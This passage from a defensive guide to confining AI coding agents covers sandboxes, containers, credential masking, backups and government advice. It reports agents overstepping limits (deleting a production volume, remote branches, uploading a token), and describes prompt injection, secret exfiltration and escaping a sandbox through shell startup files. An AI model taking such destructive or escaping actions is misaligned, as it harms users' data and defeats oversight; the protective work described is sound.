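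The prompt also has to give the user useful information. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help users tell a routine clean-up from a permanent deletion. Until agents do this reliably, the reviewer has to check the target without relying on the agent's description. At PocketOS, that would have meant looking up the volume's identifier at Railway before allowing the agent to delete the volume.

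## Confining the agent: sandboxes, containers and limited credentials

A permission prompt or a classifier works only if a person or a model correctly predicts what a command will do. Confinement depends much less on prediction, because the operating system checks each file or connection a running program tries to open and blocks any outside the limits, however the command was written.

In the earlier example, the agent ran `rm -rf "$TARGET"` on a Tuesday when TARGET held the path to Anna's home directory. If a sandbox had let the agent's commands write only to the project folder, `/Users/anna/booking`, the shell would still have filled in the path and started `rm`. But the operating system would have blocked `rm` from deleting Anna's photos and SSH keys, and `rm` would have printed a long list of errors.

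The files in the project folder would still disappear, because the folder is inside the home directory and the agent has permission to change it. The sandbox limits the loss to that folder, which may still hold a week's work.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A coding agent rarely needs to write outside its project, but the programs it runs have to read files all over the computer, such as settings and shared code. Sandboxes therefore tend to restrict writing more tightly than reading, which often leaves credentials readable.

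In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved sites. The proxy checks the site's name but by default cannot read the encrypted contents of the request.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox must restrict both network and file access. With unrestricted network access, a hijacked agent can read an SSH key and send it to an attacker. If only the network is restricted, the agent can escape the sandbox by changing files and regain network access. For example, a command with no internet access could add a line to a shell startup file. The next time the user opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox with normal network access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to shell startup files, Claude Code's own settings and Git hooks (scripts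 that Git runs automatically), even in the project folder.

An agent that can read a secret needs only one open route to send it out, because secrets are small. A session cookie, for example, fits in a single web request. If a user approves 20 sites and only one accepts uploads, the cookie can leave through that one. Anthropic warns that approving a site as broad as github.com can create such a route, and an attacker can easily have an account there. Keeping the cookie out of the agent's reach is easier than making sure that none of the 20 sites accepts uploads.

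Neither limit affects what the model's provider receives. Anthropic notes that any file the agent reads goes to the model as part of the conversation, with or without a sandbox.

### The built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex

The two products have similar limits but different starting points:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox when first installed | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
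| What they can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Internet access | Only sites that the user or the classifier approves | None until the user turns it on |
| Works directly on Windows | No | Yes |

OpenAI calls Codex's default mode workspace-write. A stricter read-only mode lets Codex inspect files but not edit them or run commands without approval, and a full-access mode removes the limits. Users who turn on network access can restrict it to particular sites. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox and allows access to expected sites, but Codex needs approval before contacting an unfamiliar one.

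Claude Code users turn on the sandbox with the command `/sandbox`. Claude Code can then run most sandboxed commands without asking for permission. But the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do MCP servers. A user who blocks sandboxed commands from reading a credential file has to add a separate permission rule to stop the file-reading tool from reading it too.

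Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox when the user expects it to be on. If a program the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user approves the retry, and in auto mode the classifier reviews it, but if the user has bypassed the checks, it runs without a prompt. Users can prevent both behaviors in the settings. To test the sandbox, a user can ask Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail if the sandbox is working.

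Li tested Codex's read-only sandbox with 83 cases, and none made a lasting change to a file inside it. The cases included Li's 55 commands that misuse viewing programs. Codex's text check had let most of those commands through. The other 28 cases tried to change the project's files or Git's internal data.

This is good evidence that the operating system stops changes that a text check misses. But Li counted only lasting changes to files, so some commands may still have read private data or started a forbidden program. The cases were also designed to get past command checks, so they are weak evidence of how well the sandbox would contain an attacker who tries to break out. In the default workspace-write mode, Codex can still change ordinary project files by design.

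### Containers, virtual machines and separate accounts

Users can also put the whole agent, including its file tools, behind a boundary:

| Method | What it protects | Effort | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Files outside the project, from changes | A setting, then exceptions for commands that fail | Readable credentials, unless the user blocks them |
| Separate user account | Other accounts' private files, including browser data | A new account, with its own tools and a copy of the project | The internet, and everything in the new account |
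| Container | All files the user has not shared with it | A list of tools to install, shared folders and network rules | Shared folders, credentials inside, and the computer's kernel |
| Virtual machine | The same files, and the computer's kernel | A second operating system, with its own memory and disk space | Shared folders and credentials inside |

A separate user account relies on the same protection that keeps people who share a computer out of each other's files. Anna could log in as a second user called "agent" and run Claude Code there. Its commands would run with that user's rights, so they could not open the cookies in Anna's own browser. This needs no special software, but it does not restrict the agent's network access. Some Linux systems also let accounts read much of each other's home directories by default.

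A container is a group of programs with its own view of the files and the network. Programs inside it can access only the folders the user has shared. On Linux, however, containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer. The kernel enforces these limits, so a flaw in it could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Anthropic describes virtual machines as the strongest separation and runs its own cloud sessions in them.

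Containers and virtual machines do not limit network access unless the user configures them to. Anthropic points out that any isolation method allowing outgoing connections can still leak whatever the agent can read. Anna's SSH keys would be less safe inside a virtual machine with an open network than if she used a container and kept the keys out of it.

### One setup, worked through

Suppose Anna wants an agent to update the packages in a booking website overnight and repair any tests that fail. Nobody will be awake to answer prompts. Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox is not sufficient by itself for unattended work, so Anna uses a container:

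1. She shares the project folder with the container and nothing else from her computer. Her browser data and SSH keys are not in the container, so no command there can read them.
2. She sets a firewall to block every outside connection except those to npm's package registry and the model's service. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that can serve as a starting point.
3. She starts a test database in a second container, with a private connection to the first, and fills it with invented customers.
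4. She creates a password that works only for that database and expires after eight hours.
5. She gives the agent its own key for the model's service, which she can cancel without affecting anything else.

Suppose the documentation of one package contains a planted instruction to collect browser cookies and send them to an attacker. If the model follows the instruction, it will find no cookies, and the firewall will block the connection to the attacker's server. If the agent reveals the database password at 2 a.m., four hours into the job, a thief can use it only until 6 a.m. The database contains only invented customers and is not connected to the internet.

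The agent could still delete the project, or send out the source code through a package registry, which accepts uploads as well as downloads. A company can block these uploads by running its own copy of the registry that only allows downloads. The agent could also write harmful code into the project, which would run with Anna's full rights if she tested the website outside the container the next morning. She should review the changes first, including any to Git hooks.

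The same limits get in the way of legitimate work:

| Task | Result | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Install an ordinary npm package | Works | None needed |
| Install a package that downloads extra files from another site | The download fails | Allow that site, or add the files beforehand |
| Look up documentation on the web | Fails | Allow the documentation site, or save a copy in the project |
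| Send changes to GitHub | Fails | Anna sends them herself after reviewing them |
| Test the website in Anna's own browser | Fails | Install a separate browser in the container |
| Start another container | Fails | Anna starts it herself |
| Run database tests after eight hours | The database rejects the password | Anna issues a new one |

Anna should not give the agent control of Docker, the program that runs her containers, because Anthropic warns that this effectively gives it access to the whole computer.

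Claude Code's built-in sandbox would cause different failures. Most database programs cannot use its proxy, so they cannot connect even to an approved address. Docker does not work inside it, and Git cannot connect over SSH on a Mac. Users can list commands to run outside the sandbox, but these run with the user's full rights. If Anna exempted a database script in the project folder, the agent could edit the script and then run it without the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's example adds a rule that makes Claude Code ask the user before each run, and Anthropic advises reviewing the script at that point.

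Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. This effort is harder to justify for someone who works on a different project every day than for a team that can set up one container and use it for months. People in a hurry may be tempted to turn off the firewall the first time an installation fails, when they only needed to allow one more site.

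### Credentials an agent can use but not read

An expiring password limits how long a thief can use it. A tool can also keep the real credential away from the agent. Claude Code can "mask" a credential so that a sandboxed command receives only a placeholder. When the command sends a request to an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential before forwarding the request. If the agent prints the credential or saves it in a log, only the placeholder appears.

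Unless the user names the site each token belongs to, the proxy inserts the real value into requests to every approved site, including one that an attacker might be able to read. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which is still experimental. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks access to credential files instead of masking them, so programs that need those files stop working.

Masking prevents the agent from leaking a token but not from misusing it. If PocketOS had masked its Railway token but let the agent use it with Railway, the request to delete the volume would still have worked. Preventing misuse requires either a token with fewer permissions or a check on how the agent uses it. Claude Code on the web has such a check for Git. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox, and a proxy attaches it only after confirming, for example, that the agent is sending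 changes only to the agreed branch.

### Limiting the damage when confinement fails

Sandboxes have had security flaws, and they restrict only the commands that run inside them, so it is worth preparing for an agent that gets past the limits.

The backup has to be out of the agent's reach, which rules out a drive that stays plugged in and online storage whose password is on the same computer. A separate backup machine can connect to Anna's computer and collect the files, so that her computer has no password for the backup. Anna could also use a storage service that keeps deleted files for a fixed period that the uploading account cannot shorten. A folder that only synchronizes with the cloud is weaker protection, because it copies deletions too.

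A remote Git repository keeps every version a developer has sent to it, but it doesn't have anything written since then, and it often leaves out databases and large data files. An agent may also be able to damage the remote copy. Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote repository. In other incidents, agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. Services such as GitHub let owners protect important branches from deletion, and the agent's credential should not include the right to remove that protection.

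Backups don't protect against data theft, where it matters more which accounts the agent can reach. A browser profile is a separate set of cookies, passwords and history within one browser. An agent that controls a browser should have its own profile, logged in only to the accounts it needs. If that profile isn't logged in to Anna's email, an agent that follows a planted instruction to send an email won't find her inbox open. A separate profile also limits misuse on Anna's own computer, which device-bound sessions do not prevent.

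However, a separate browser profile does not protect Anna's main profile from shell commands, because both are in the same home directory and an unconfined command can read either. She would still need a container, a separate user account or a rule that blocks access to the browser's files.

### What government agencies advise

Several governments have published similar advice, mostly for organizations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that runs with all of a developer's SSH keys and cloud credentials does not meet that standard.

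The guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, isolation between agents, and logs that agents cannot change. It also includes denylists as one of several layers. It calls for a person to approve or review actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as outgoing network connections or the deletion of critical records. Approving every connection separately would produce the stream of prompts that Anthropic's testers clicked through. A list of approved sites is more practical, because a person has to consider each site only once.

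The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more specific interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of AI systems taking unsanctioned actions. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes sandboxing as a recommendation for higher-risk uses. The stricter reading seems sensible for a coding agent with shell access.

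The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connections, with the model running locally. Anna's container falls between these extremes because it has to contact the model's service. The NCSC also lists logged-in sessions, keys and passwords among the things a malfunctioning agent could affect. It advises organizations to make sure they can stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program.

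American agencies followed in October with voluntary guidance for more specialized readers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes advice to AI developers on strengthening the sandboxes in which they test new models. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports ten practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) is closer to everyday development and is meant for anyone in an organization who uses or oversees vibe coding, the practice of describing a program in ordinary words and letting a model write it.
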